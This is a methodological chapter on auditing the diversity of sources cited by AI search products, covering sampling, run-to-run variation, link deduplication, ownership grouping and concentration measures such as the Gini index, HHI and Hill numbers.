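Auditors know least about the effect of the user. They can state a persona in the question ("I'm a landlord in Oakland") or use an account with a history, but most log out and clear their cookies so that each run starts fresh. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) cites one study of logged-in use that found differences in behaviour, but that study used only 13 prompts. Grossman's team compared automated searches with searches from one researcher's own Google account, and the sources in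 AI Overviews matched as closely as they did between two automated collections. But one account is weak evidence about other users, such as someone who has spent months reading landlords' forums, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations could adapt its answers further.

### Public product or developer interface

The developer interface is easier to automate, but its citations are a poor guide to those in the public product. Uberti-Bona Marin's team put 117 shopping questions to the public versions of ChatGPT and Gemini and sent each question to the matching developer interface a fraction of a second later. They measured how many domains the two answers shared by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of sources in both answers divided by the number of distinct sources in either:

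J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two answers cite five sources each and have three in common, there are seven distinct sources and the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. The average overlap between the public product and the developer interface was 0.12 for ChatGPT and 0.15 for Gemini. Two runs of the public product had an overlap of 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.30 for Gemini, so random variation accounts for only part of the difference between the product and the interface. The kinds of source also differed, with YouTube 44 percentage points more likely to appear in answers from Gemini's developer interface than in those from its public page.

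Encarnación's team found even less overlap for ChatGPT. They asked both versions 401 multiple-choice questions from two safety tests, three times each, and pooled each version's sources for each question. Only 7% of the cited domains appeared in both pools. Multiple-choice questions are an unusual use of web search, but the result is consistent with the shopping study.

Adjusting the developer settings may not close the gap. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that the available controls did not reproduce the public chatbots' behaviour. It points to the layers between the model and the user, such as retrieval rules and personalisation, which outsiders can't inspect. *Sources of Truth* (2026) notes that an auditor also can't confirm that the API and the chatbot run the same model.

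Even two public versions of the same platform can cite different sources. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) compared the phone app and website of four Chinese platforms on 614 queries. The researchers pooled the runs for each query so that chance variation would not be mistaken for a difference between versions, and still found systematic differences in the sources cited.

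Auditors therefore need data from the public product to make claims about what users see. Developer records are still useful for studying the search stage, as long as the auditor reports them as results for a separate system.

### Questions that produce no search or no AI answer

Many queries will produce no AI answer for the auditor to score. In the largest recent count, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending queries to Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Just over half the queries were about sport, and the 2,166 about politics produced 162 overviews (7.5%).

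Grossman's team, by contrast, got an overview for 93.8% of queries asking what a given American politician is known for. The team's rate for trending queries was 8.1%, close to that of Xu and colleagues. This suggests that the type of query explains most of the difference, so no single rate describes how often Google answers political questions with AI.

Chatbots also often answer without citing sources. In logs from 2025, Strauss and colleagues found that Gemini models visited no website for 34% of answers and gave no citation in 92%. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026), a study of commercial questions, found no citations in 57.8% of ChatGPT's runs.

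Missing answers bias a score when they are more common for some questions than for others. Suppose an auditor asks 50 empirical questions about rent control and 50 about values. If Google shows an overview for 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, the auditor has 45 answers to empirical questions and 5 to questions about values. A diversity score averaged over those 50 answers barely measures how Google handles disputes over values.

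Before giving any diversity score, the auditor should report, for each type of question, how often the system gave an AI answer, searched (where this is visible) and cited anything. Comparisons between systems also need a common set of questions. Grossman's team kept the 7,439 queries for which all three Google systems returned sources. That makes the comparison fair, but the results apply only to the kinds of queries that all three will answer.

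### How much the sources change between runs

Asking the same question a minute later can return different sources. Developers can often reduce a model's randomness with a setting called temperature, but *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) reports that the setting was unavailable when search was switched on. The researchers instead asked each political question five times.

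Schulte and colleagues put 32 German-language questions from four Swiss consumer markets, including telecoms and running shoes, to four systems up to ten times each. Among runs within 24 hours of each other, the average overlap in sources was 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the market. They also collected answers daily for about six weeks and found a similar overlap from one day to the next, 0.34 to 0.42. Most of the daily change in their data therefore looks like chance variation in the systems.

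They say an overlap of 0.35 means that about 65% of sources change from one day to the next, which overstates the turnover. If both lists are the same length, about half of each list appears in the other at that overlap.

Sielinski submitted his 600 questions to Gemini, Perplexity and OpenAI's SearchGPT once a day for nine days. He also ran the running-gear questions every ten minutes for about four hours. Most web pages would not change in that time, but the shares of citations going to leading sites still fluctuated. The table compares these results with those of two other studies.

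| Study | OpenAI | Gemini | Perplexity | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulte and colleagues | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.28 | – |
| Sielinski (medians) | 0.33–0.40 | 0.29–0.31 | 0.50 | – |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.30 | – | 0.46 |
| Grossman and colleagues | – | 0.46 | – | 0.66 |

All four studies found substantial variation, but the steadiest systems differed from study to study. Gemini had the highest overlap in Schulte's data and the lowest in Sielinski's. The studies differ in language, subject, dates and means of access, so an auditor has to measure stability afresh instead of reusing a figure from one of them.

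Some answers are much more stable. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) repeated 120 health queries in 12 countries during May 2026. Answers within a country were often identical, and the researchers judged the remaining differences minor. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that stability depends mostly on the individual question, which accounted for about two thirds of the variation in their scores. Topic, system and country together accounted for less than 5%. Testing a few questions is therefore a poor way to estimate how stable the answers to the rest of the set will be.

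Differences between systems are generally larger than differences between runs. Grossman's team collected results from Google's ordinary search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7 and 8 December 2025, and each returned about nine sources per query. The average overlap in exact pages was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary search, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary search, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Two runs of ordinary search overlapped by 0.78.

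Part of the gap arises because some publishers block crawlers. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and the New York Times, all of which block a Google crawler that gathers material for Gemini. Overlap is also low between ordinary search engines, and Google's ordinary results overlapped even less with Bing's than with the results of Google's two AI systems.

Two authors in the table have commercial ties. Sielinski works for the company IQRush, and Schulte is affiliated with Aurora Intelligence, which supplied data for the daily analysis. Companies that track brands in AI answers stand to gain from advice to measure more often. But the university researchers in the table also found that sources change from run to run.

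Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs per question per day for tracking brands and eight for tracking sources, but their test understates the error. They drew smaller samples from their ten runs and checked how close each came to the ten-run average. A sample of eight includes most of the ten runs, so its average is bound to be close to theirs. For estimates of how often an answer mentions a brand, they report a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 0.37 for one run and 0.06 for eight. Eight fresh runs would have a standard error of about 0.37/√8, or 0.13, and reducing it to 0.10 would take about 14 runs.

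The right number of runs also depends on what the auditor wants to know. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues looked at which item an answer listed first. Eight runs were almost always enough to identify the item most often listed first when it led by 40 points or more. When the top two items were within 10 points of each other, eight runs were enough only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time.

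### Why 2,000 citations are not 2,000 observations

Suppose an auditor asks 200 questions once each and gets ten citations per answer, and one newspaper receives 10% of the 2,000 citations. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p from n independent observations is:

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

With p at 0.1 and n at 2,000, the margin is plus or minus 1.3 percentage points. But the citations in an answer come from the same question and search, and a model may cite several pages from one site. If one citation in an answer is to the newspaper, another is more likely to be too, so the second adds less information.

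The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this likeness. It is 0 if citations in the same answer are no more alike than citations from different answers, and 1 if each answer gives the newspaper either all its citations or none. With m citations per answer, the design effect shows how much the likeness inflates the variance:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 2,000 citations carry as much information as 2,000/2.8, or about 714, independent ones. Using 714 in the first formula widens the margin of error from ±1.3 to ±2.2 percentage points.

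Sielinski's results suggest that a correlation of 0.2 is realistic. On Perplexity, runnersworld.com received 13.4% of roughly 4,500 citations, with a 95% interval 4.7 points wide. If the citations had been independent, the interval would have been about 2.0 points wide. The design effect was therefore about 5.6, which at 22.5 citations per answer implies a correlation of about 0.2. His interval for everydayhealth.com on Gemini implies about the same correlation, but the design effect was about 9 because Gemini averaged 40 citations per answer. For tomsguide.com on SearchGPT, the correlation was closer to 0.6.

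Longer lists of citations therefore help less than they seem to. When ρ is 0.2, ten citations in an answer are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones and 40 are equivalent to about 4.5, with an upper limit of five.

In practice the auditor doesn't need to estimate ρ. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, allows for the clustering if it resamples whole questions:

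1. Draw 200 questions at random from the 200 in the audit, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep every run and every citation belonging to each question drawn.
3. Recalculate the newspaper's share of all citations in the new sample.
4. Repeat the process 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Sielinski resampled whole answers, which is equivalent to resampling questions if each question has one answer. If there are several runs per question, resampling answers would treat runs of the same question as unrelated and make the confidence interval too narrow.

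To compare two outlets or two systems, the auditor should calculate the difference between them in every resample and form an interval from those differences. Two shares can differ reliably even when their separate intervals overlap. Sielinski reports that tomsguide.com received 9.5% of citations, with an interval of 5.5% to 12.5%, and runnersworld.com received 6.0%, with an interval of 4.0% to 8.0%. He concludes from the overlap that the two are statistically indistinguishable, but the overlap alone doesn't establish that.

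### More questions or more runs?

An auditor who can afford 200 answers could ask 200 questions once or 40 questions five times. Runs of the same question resemble one another, so the second plan has a larger design effect. Suppose ρ is still 0.2 within an answer, and the correlation between citations in different runs of the same question is 0.1. Each citation then has 9 others in its own answer and 40 in the other four runs:

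Design effect = 1 + 9 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.1 = 6.8

The 2,000 citations now give only as much information as about 294 independent ones, and the margin of error around the 10% share grows to 3.4 percentage points. Using 200 different questions is clearly better for estimating an average over a population of questions.

Researchers need repeated runs to make claims about a particular question and to separate a system's randomness from real differences between questions. Repeated runs also find sources that a single run misses. In the shopping study, the average number of distinct domains that ChatGPT cited per question rose from 2.65 after one run to 5.56 after three. Systems being compared therefore need the same number of runs. A reasonable compromise is to run the full question set two or three times and a random subset of perhaps 20 questions 15 times or more.

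The same formulas give the sample size for a chosen margin. To estimate a 10% share to within 1 percentage point, the auditor needs about 3,460 independent citations. With a design effect of 2.8, that means about 9,700 actual citations, or 970 answers with ten citations each. A margin of 2.5 points requires a much smaller sample. For the leading sites in his data, Sielinski estimates that this margin requires 40–50 questions on Gemini, about 100 on Perplexity and at least 150 on SearchGPT.

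Sielinski advises fixing the sample size in advance, because his uncertainty intervals for SearchGPT sometimes narrowed and then widened again as he added questions. An auditor who stopped while the intervals were narrow would understate the uncertainty. In a later paper, *From Stochastic to Stable* (Sielinski, 2026), he instead proposes collecting answers until the ranking of domains settles and the differences between their shares exceed the uncertainty in them. This stopping rule could save money in routine monitoring. A fixed sample size is safer in a published audit, because readers can check it against the plan and the auditor can't stop when the result looks convenient.

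## Turning links into a count of distinct sources

After collecting the answers, the auditor has to turn their links into a count of distinct sources. Several links may lead to the same page, publisher or piece of reporting, so the count depends on which links the auditor groups together as one source. The auditor should include the grouping rules in the published plan, along with the baseline and the questions, and should also publish the original links so that other people can group them differently.

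### Cleaning the links

Some links hide the publisher behind a redirect, an address that forwards the reader to another page. The auditor should expand these first, and quickly, because they can expire. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions over 90 days through the developer interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Some of Gemini's redirects expired before the researchers could follow them, so they could count those links only by the website named in their titles.

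One page can also have several addresses. Chen and Koudas removed tracking tags, "www." and trailing slashes so that the variants would match. Strauss and colleagues removed all parameters, the part of an address after a question mark. That works for most news sites, but on YouTube this part identifies the video, so the rule would count all YouTube videos as one page.

Next, the auditor removes links that aren't sources for the answer, such as login pages, images, advertisements and the provider's own help pages, and counts broken links separately. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked the tools to identify each article. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the Columbia Journalism Review's article on the test, reports that Grok 3's answers to 200 prompts contained 154 citations that led to error pages.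 Grok 2 often linked to a publisher's homepage instead of the article. Newer models may do better, but checking for broken links is still worthwhile, because an invented address on a newspaper's site would otherwise add to that newspaper's count.

The auditor then merges subdomains and national editions. The BBC, for example, publishes at both bbc.com and bbc.co.uk, which most audits should treat as one outlet. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) reduced 366,087 citations to 83,533 domains. The 1,795 domains that were on lists of news sites received 9% of the citations.

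Google's models cited indiatimes.com more than any other news domain in Yang's data. That domain hosts both the *Times of India* and the *Economic Times*, so its high rank partly reflects the decision to count it as one source. *Synthetic Sources?* listed the *Times of India*'s subdomain separately.

No automatic rule gets all of these cases right. Each Substack subdomain is a different publication, while PubMed Central holds papers from thousands of journals at one address. That archive appears often in the data of *Synthetic Sources?*. The auditor therefore needs a list of exceptions, at least for the most cited domains. Counting national editions as separate outlets is easier to defend if they have separate newsrooms.

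### Copies and owners

Different outlets often carry the same report. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) looked for copies among 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019. It broke the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping five-word sequences and linked articles from different outlets when their sequences had an estimated Jaccard overlap of at least 0.6. This linked 18.9% of the articles to a copy in another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so missed many copies.

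The researchers classified 150 of the linked pairs. In 52, both outlets had run the same news agency story, and in 40 they belonged to the same company and shared content. Another 31 came from other licensed material, press releases or republication. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by standard text such as paywall notices. Deleting lines that appeared in at least 20 articles raised the share of correct matches from 82% to 97%, but also removed seven genuine copies from the matches.

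The method also found 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of 600 articles that language models had reworded, so an auditor who uses it will tend to overcount original reports. The method also requires the text of the cited pages, and Chen and Koudas could extract usable text from only 63% of theirs. The auditor should report how many pages were untraceable rather than assume they were original.

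To find the original reporter, the auditor can look for an agency credit or a note naming the first publisher. The earliest date is a weaker clue because, in Metales and colleagues' data, the earliest copy was often on the site of an agency's client rather than the agency's own.

Copies can also affect the answer. The same researchers showed language models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which was not a statistically significant increase.

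Some copies appear because a publisher has blocked the AI company's crawler. CJR found that ChatGPT cited Yahoo's copy of an article from USA Today, which blocks ChatGPT's crawler. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC restricts AI crawlers, and most of the models reached their correct answers through secondary sources, so a publisher's reporting can shape an answer that doesn't link to it.

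The last step is to group outlets by owner. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) used Wikipedia and Wikidata to assign owners to 9,761 news domains. For 638 American domains, these labels matched an independent directory 73.5% of the time, or 93.6% if the previous owner also counted as a match. Most of the mismatches therefore came from recent sales that Wikipedia did not yet show.

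The auditor should use each outlet's owner on the day of collection. On 6 October 2026, Paramount Skydance acquired Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner, so an audit from September should count two owners and an audit from November one. When an outlet has several owners, Carragher and Carley divide it equally among them. They also treat all of a country's state-controlled media as having a single owner. Grouping outlets by owner raised their index of web traffic concentration by a factor of 1.30 in the median country. Some owners are hard to identify, including those behind partisan sites that pose as local news.

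The table applies these steps to an invented answer about rent control. The answer contained 11 links, including one to a login page and two to duplicates of other pages at different addresses.

| Page | Domain | Outlet | Owner | Original report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Herald (.com) | Herald | Northgate | Agency story on rents |
| 2 | Herald (.com) | Herald | Northgate | Herald story on council vote |
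| 3 | Herald (.co.uk) | Herald | Northgate | Agency story on rents |
| 4 | Valley Post | Valley Post | Northgate | Agency story on rents |
| 5 | Newsportal | Newsportal | Newsportal | Agency story on rents |
| 6 | Newsportal | Newsportal | Newsportal | Herald story on council vote |
| 7 | Radio Nine | Radio Nine | Radio Nine | Agency story on rents |
| 8 | Tenants' union | Tenants' union | Tenants' union | Union's survey |
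| **Distinct: 8** | **6** | **5** | **4** | **3** |

The news agency supplied five of the eight pages but isn't in the list of outlets. The count of original reports won't always be the lowest, since one owner can publish many of them. Outlets are the natural unit for describing what readers see, and owners for describing who controls it. An auditor who wants to know how much independent evidence supports an answer should count original reports.

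### How much each citation counts

The auditor must also decide how much weight to give each citation. Suppose another answer has five links. The first goes to a tenants' union, the next three to different articles in the Herald and the last to a university study. The answer makes ten factual statements. The union's page supports two of them, the Herald articles support two between them and the study supports the other six.

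| Weighting | Tenants' union | Herald | University study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every citation | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Presence in the answer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Position | 44% | 47% | 9% |
| Share of text supported | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Counting every citation is the simplest method, but it counts an outlet several times when one answer cites several of its pages. It also gives an answer with 40 links as much weight as ten answers with four links each. The auditor can correct this imbalance between answers by giving every answer the same total weight and dividing that weight among its links.

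Presence counts an outlet once per answer, however many links it has there. Auditors usually report it as a percentage of answers, which isn't comparable with a percentage of links. *AI and Elections*, a study by the American non-profit States United, gives both kinds of figure. ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 39.4% of its answers, and Wikipedia received 12.3% of all 3,481 links in the study. If every answer had ten links and 39.4% of answers had one link to a state site, those sites would receive 3.9% of the links.

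Weighting by position counts links near the top more heavily. The table uses one of Tannenbaum's measures, in which the first link counts 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. However, the order can mean different things in different products. The first link may be the most important source in one product but only support the opening sentence in another.

Weighting by the text supported comes closest to measuring what the reader takes in, but it is also the hardest to calculate. The auditor can check each statement against the cited pages, as Huang and colleagues did, or estimate each page's use from its resemblance to the answer. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, analysed a score of the second kind:

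Influence = 0.20 × min(r/3, 1) + 0.15 × (1 − f) + 0.20 × c + 0.25 × s + 0.20 × o

In this formula, r is the number of times the answer refers to the page, f is how far through the answer the first reference comes, and c is the share of paragraphs that refer to the page. Similarity in vocabulary is measured by s, and o is the average overlap in two-word and three-word phrases. For example, the score is 0.50 if the answer refers to the page twice, the first reference comes a tenth of the way through, half the paragraphs refer to the page, s is 0.4, and o is 0.15.

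ChatGPT averaged 6.9 citations per prompt, with a mean influence score of 0.27. Perplexity averaged 16.4 citations and Google 12.1, both with a mean score of 0.06. Part of the difference in scores may be arithmetic, because each source can cover more of the paragraphs when there are fewer sources. The five weights are also a matter of judgement, and similar wording doesn't prove that a page supports a claim.

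Chinese platforms also differ in how much their answers draw on the sources they cite. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* graded citations on this and classed 22.3% of Doubao's as deep, compared with 7.8% for Tencent's Yuanbao.

For most audits, presence is a sensible main weighting because it is easy to reproduce and a system can't change it by repeating links. Weighting a sample by how much text each source supports would then show whether the main result is misleading.

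### Answers without citations

An answer with no citations has no source diversity to score. Leaving such answers out without saying so makes a system that rarely cites look better than it is, while scoring them as zero combines whether a system cites with which sources it chooses. The audit already reports how often each system cites anything, so the auditor can calculate diversity from only the answers with citations. The average number of sources is useful both with and without the uncited answers. If 40 of 100 answers cite nothing and the other 60 cite five outlets each, the average is five per answer with citations and three per answer overall.

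Overlap has a similar problem, since the Jaccard score for two empty lists is zero divided by zero. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues calculated overlap only for pairs in which both answers showed a source.

The share of answers without citations also depends on what the auditor counts as a citation. Perplexity cited nothing in 95.8% of the answers that Chen and Koudas collected on home internet, but Zhang, He and Yao recorded more than 16 citations per prompt for the same company. This is probably because Chen and Koudas counted only addresses linked in the answer, and Perplexity's developer interface can return its sources in a separate list. Chen and Koudas found no citations in 15.6% of Gemini's answers. In browser tests the year before, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, found none in 38% of Gemini's answers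 and 82% of Grok's.

Where records allow, the auditor should separate answers written without a search from those where the model searched but cited nothing. Chen and Koudas later reran their 651 home internet questions through ChatGPT's developer interface to see when it searched. Among the answers they had collected earlier, 83.1% had no citations when the same question did not trigger a search in the rerun, compared with 7.1% when it did. Most of the ChatGPT answers without citations in this study were therefore probably written without a search.

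### From search to citation

For each question in this second round, ChatGPT wrote about four search queries, retrieved 26 pages and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages at the top of its search results and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. All 22,315 cited addresses appeared in the search results, so none of these links came from the model's memory.

Top pages get part of their advantage from position alone. Chen and Koudas gave the model behind ChatGPT the same eight sources in different orders. The model cited a source in 60% of answers when that source came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

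The cited pages also differed in type from the retrieved ones. At the same search rank, the odds of being cited were 0.30 times as high for Reddit threads as for other pages, and 1.71 times as high for companies' own pages. ChatGPT often finds forum posts but leaves them out, so someone who audited only its citations would wrongly conclude that it seldom finds them. The study used small models and commercial questions, so the pattern may differ for political ones.

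Strauss and colleagues counted the pages that models visited but did not credit. Their attribution gap is the number of relevant pages in the model's search log minus the number of pages it cites. They excluded numbered citations that led nowhere and links to pages missing from the log. The table gives medians per answer for the spring 2025 logs.

| Models | Pages visited | Pages cited | Attribution gap |
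|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Google (Gemini) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Part of the difference is because Perplexity visits more pages. The researchers therefore also estimated the gap for a typical current affairs question with five search results. Their model multiplies the chance of any gap by the expected size of the gap when there is one. They estimated 3.0 uncredited pages for Gemini, 3.1 for Perplexity and 0.2 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's figure is probably too low because OpenAI appears to have trimmed its logs.

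Strauss and colleagues also compared pairs of models on the same question. Each extra page visited added 0.19 to 0.45 citations, depending on the model. Perplexity's own models covered almost that whole range, which suggests design choices matter more than which company built the system.

The researchers describe the gap as exploitation of the web. The data don't fully support that description, because the researchers assumed that every page in the log was relevant, and a model may open a page and find nothing useful in it. A gap of zero isn't always good, since a model that visits no pages also scores zero. The gap also doesn't show which kinds of source go uncredited. To find out, the auditor can group the visited and cited pages by outlet or type and calculate the total variation distance between the two sets of shares.

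### The 2026 US Senate races

*Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026), published in the newsletter Free Systems, is the most detailed recent audit of these stages in politics. Miyazaki and Thompson asked five AI models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races every day from 17 October to 3 November. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model per race per day.

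The models already differed in what they searched for. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and focused on the candidates' positions, while Grok searched for the candidates, the issues and how to vote.

About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own sites. More than half of Claude's citations were to news, and it also cited Wikipedia and polls but almost never government or campaign sites. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on election results, more often than any site that averages polls.

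Most pairs of models had less than 10% of their sources in common when asked the same question on the same day. Two runs of one system also differ, but the studies in the previous section mostly found overlaps of 0.23 or more between such runs, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the difference between models. A voter who consulted two models would usually have seen two nearly separate sets of sources. The results don't show whether the two answers favoured different candidates.

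The unit of counting also affects overlap. In Tannenbaum's small commercial test, the average overlap between systems was 0.008 for exact pages and 0.027 for domains. Among news outlets in the Senate audit, GPT relied most on AP, Claude on Yahoo, Gemini on PBS and Grok on the New York Times. Yahoo republishes articles from other organisations, including AP, so some of Claude's Yahoo links may lead to the same reporting as GPT's AP links. Miyazaki and Thompson's figure may so understate how much the models' news had in common. An auditor could check this by tracing the Yahoo articles to their original publishers.

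## Measuring how concentrated the citations are

Once the links are grouped, the auditor has a list of outlets and the number of citations each one received. Several formulas can summarise how concentrated that list is, and they can disagree about which of two systems is more concentrated. Three invented systems show how:

- System A cites eight outlets 16, 8, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2 and 2 times, which makes 40 citations.
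- System B cites four outlets ten times each, which also makes 40.
- System C has the same citations as A, plus one citation to each of eight more outlets. That makes 48 citations to 16 outlets.

C offers readers everything that A does and eight further outlets, so a good measure of diversity should not place C below A.

### Top-k share, the Lorenz curve and the Gini index

The top-k share is the percentage of citations that go to the k most cited outlets. It is easy to explain, but the ranking of systems can depend on k. The top outlet receives 40% of the citations in A, 25% in B and 33% in C. The top three receive 70%, 75% and 58%. B is the least concentrated system if k is 1 and the most concentrated if k is 3, so the auditor should fix k in the published plan.

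The Lorenz curve uses the whole list of outlets, ordered from least to most cited. It plots the running share of citations against the running share of outlets. If every outlet has the same number of citations, the curve is a straight diagonal. In A, the least cited half of the outlets has 20% of the citations and the least cited three quarters have 40%, so the curve falls below the diagonal.

The Gini index is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. It is 0 when all outlets are equal and approaches 1 when one outlet out of many has nearly everything. An equivalent formula adds up the differences between every pair of outlets:

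G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of outlets, xᵢ is the number of citations to outlet i, and x̄ is the average per outlet. For A, the differences add up to 272 and the denominator is 2 × 64 × 5 = 640, so the index is 0.425. B scores 0 and C scores 0.51.

By this measure, B is the best of the three and C the worst. C scores worse than A because its extra outlets have one citation each, which increases the inequality among the outlets cited. The Gini index measures only how evenly citations are spread, so a system that cited two outlets equally would get the same perfect score as one that cited two thousand equally.

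One repair is to calculate the index over a fixed list of outlets, with zeros for those a system never cites. If N outlets are on the list and a system cites n of them, the new value is:

G′ = 1 − (n/N)(1 − G)

On a list of the 16 outlets in the example, C scores 0.51, A 0.71 and B 0.75, which reverses the order. But the scores now depend on the length of the list, and with 1,000 outlets all three systems would score above 0.99.

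### HHI, entropy and effective numbers

Economists measure the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = Σ pᵢ²

For A this is 0.4² + 0.2² + 2 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.23. The index is also the probability that two citations picked at random, with replacement, go to the same outlet. B scores 0.25 and C 0.163, so C is the least concentrated on this measure. Competition regulators usually multiply the index by 10,000, which would make A's score 2,300.

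The largest share alone sets limits on the HHI. The index is at least the square of that share, which is one of the terms in the sum, and at most the share itself. A's top outlet has 40% of the citations, so A's HHI must be between 0.16 and 0.40. These limits are useful for checking published audits, many of which report the top share but not the full list.

Shannon entropy comes from information theory and measures how uncertain an observer would be about which outlet a randomly chosen citation goes to:

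H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

It is 1.75 for A, 1.39 for B and 2.25 for C. Higher values mean more diversity, but few readers would know whether 1.75 is a lot.

An auditor can convert either measure to an effective number of sources, which is the number of equally cited sources that would give the same score. If n sources have equal shares, the HHI is 1/n and the entropy H is ln n, so the effective number is 1/HHI or e^H. For A, it is 1/0.23 = 4.3 by the HHI and e^1.75 = 5.7 by entropy.

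The two results differ because entropy gives more weight to rarely cited outlets. Ecologists treat them as members of one family, called Hill numbers, in which the order q controls that weight:

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

At order q = 0, the formula counts every cited outlet equally. At q = 2, it gives 1/HHI. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but its result approaches e^H as q approaches 1. At very high orders, only the largest share matters.

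| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlets cited (order 0) | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Effective number, order 1 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| Effective number, order 2 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| 1 ÷ largest share (infinite order) | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| HHI | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.163 |
| Gini index | 0.425 | 0 | 0.51 |

C is ahead of A at every order, as it should be. A is ahead of B at order 2 but behind at order 3, where A scores 3.7. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, a mathematical treatment of the subject, describes these orders as a range of viewpoints, none of them right or wrong. Low orders suit someone who thinks every species matters, and high orders suit someone interested in how the common species share the territory. His example is the great apes, which include eight species, although 99.99% of the animals are human. Their Hill number is 8 at order 0 and almost exactly 1 at order 2.

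Effective numbers also satisfy the replication principle, which Van Dam (2019) describes in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*. Under this principle, pooling two collections that have the same shares but no types in common should double the diversity. Suppose a second system has A's pattern of shares but cites eight entirely different outlets. Pooling the two raises the effective number from 4.3 to 8.7 at order 2 and from 5.7 to 11.5 at order 1. Entropy rises by only 40%, from 1.75 to 2.44, and the Gini index stays at 0.425.

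Order 1 is a reasonable main score for most audits. Reporting the number of outlets and the order-2 score beside it shows how much the result depends on rarely cited outlets. The Gini index is still worth reporting for comparison with the many earlier studies that used it. None of these measures accounts for disparity.

### News citations in Search Arena

The fault in the Gini index affects real comparisons, including the largest published one for news. In that comparison, Yang used 24,069 conversations from Search Arena, recorded over seven weeks between March and May 2025. Members of the public typed their own questions and each received answers from two of 12 search-using models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. This avoids relying on questions invented by researchers, although most of the questions were not about politics.

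Yang identified news sites using a list compiled from news directories, academic datasets and rating services such as NewsGuard, then pooled the models by provider. Pooling was reasonable because models from the same company cited news sites in similar proportions. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical, was 0.82 to 0.99 between models from the same company and 0.11 to 0.58 between models from different companies.

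We calculated the last column of the table from the paper's list of each provider's top 20 sites and their shares of citations. Adding the squares of those shares gives the smallest possible HHI. To get the largest, we assumed that every other site has as many citations as the one in 20th place.

| Provider | News citations | News sites cited | Top site | Top 20 sites | Gini | Effective number (order 2) |
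|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7,643 | 707 | 22.8% | 67.3% | 0.83 | about 12 |
| Google | 5,396 | 881 | 4.3% | 31.9% | 0.69 | 80–160 |
| Perplexity | 19,826 | 1,430 | 3.2% | 28.5% | 0.77 | 95–205 |

Perplexity has a higher Gini index than Google, which suggests more concentration, but its top 20 sites receive a smaller share of its citations. Yang attributes the difference partly to the many sites that Perplexity cited only once or twice, as happened with system C. On a fixed list of the 1,795 news sites that at least one provider cited, the order reverses, with Perplexity's index at 0.82 and Google's at 0.85.

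The Gini index also shows only a small difference between OpenAI and Perplexity, at 0.83 against 0.77, but Perplexity's effective number of news sites is at least seven times OpenAI's. OpenAI's models cited 707 news sites, but their citations were as concentrated as if they had used about 12 sites equally. Reuters and the Associated Press received 35% of the citations. Both are news agencies, so some of the concentration may arise because OpenAI's models cite the original report where another system would cite a newspaper's copy.

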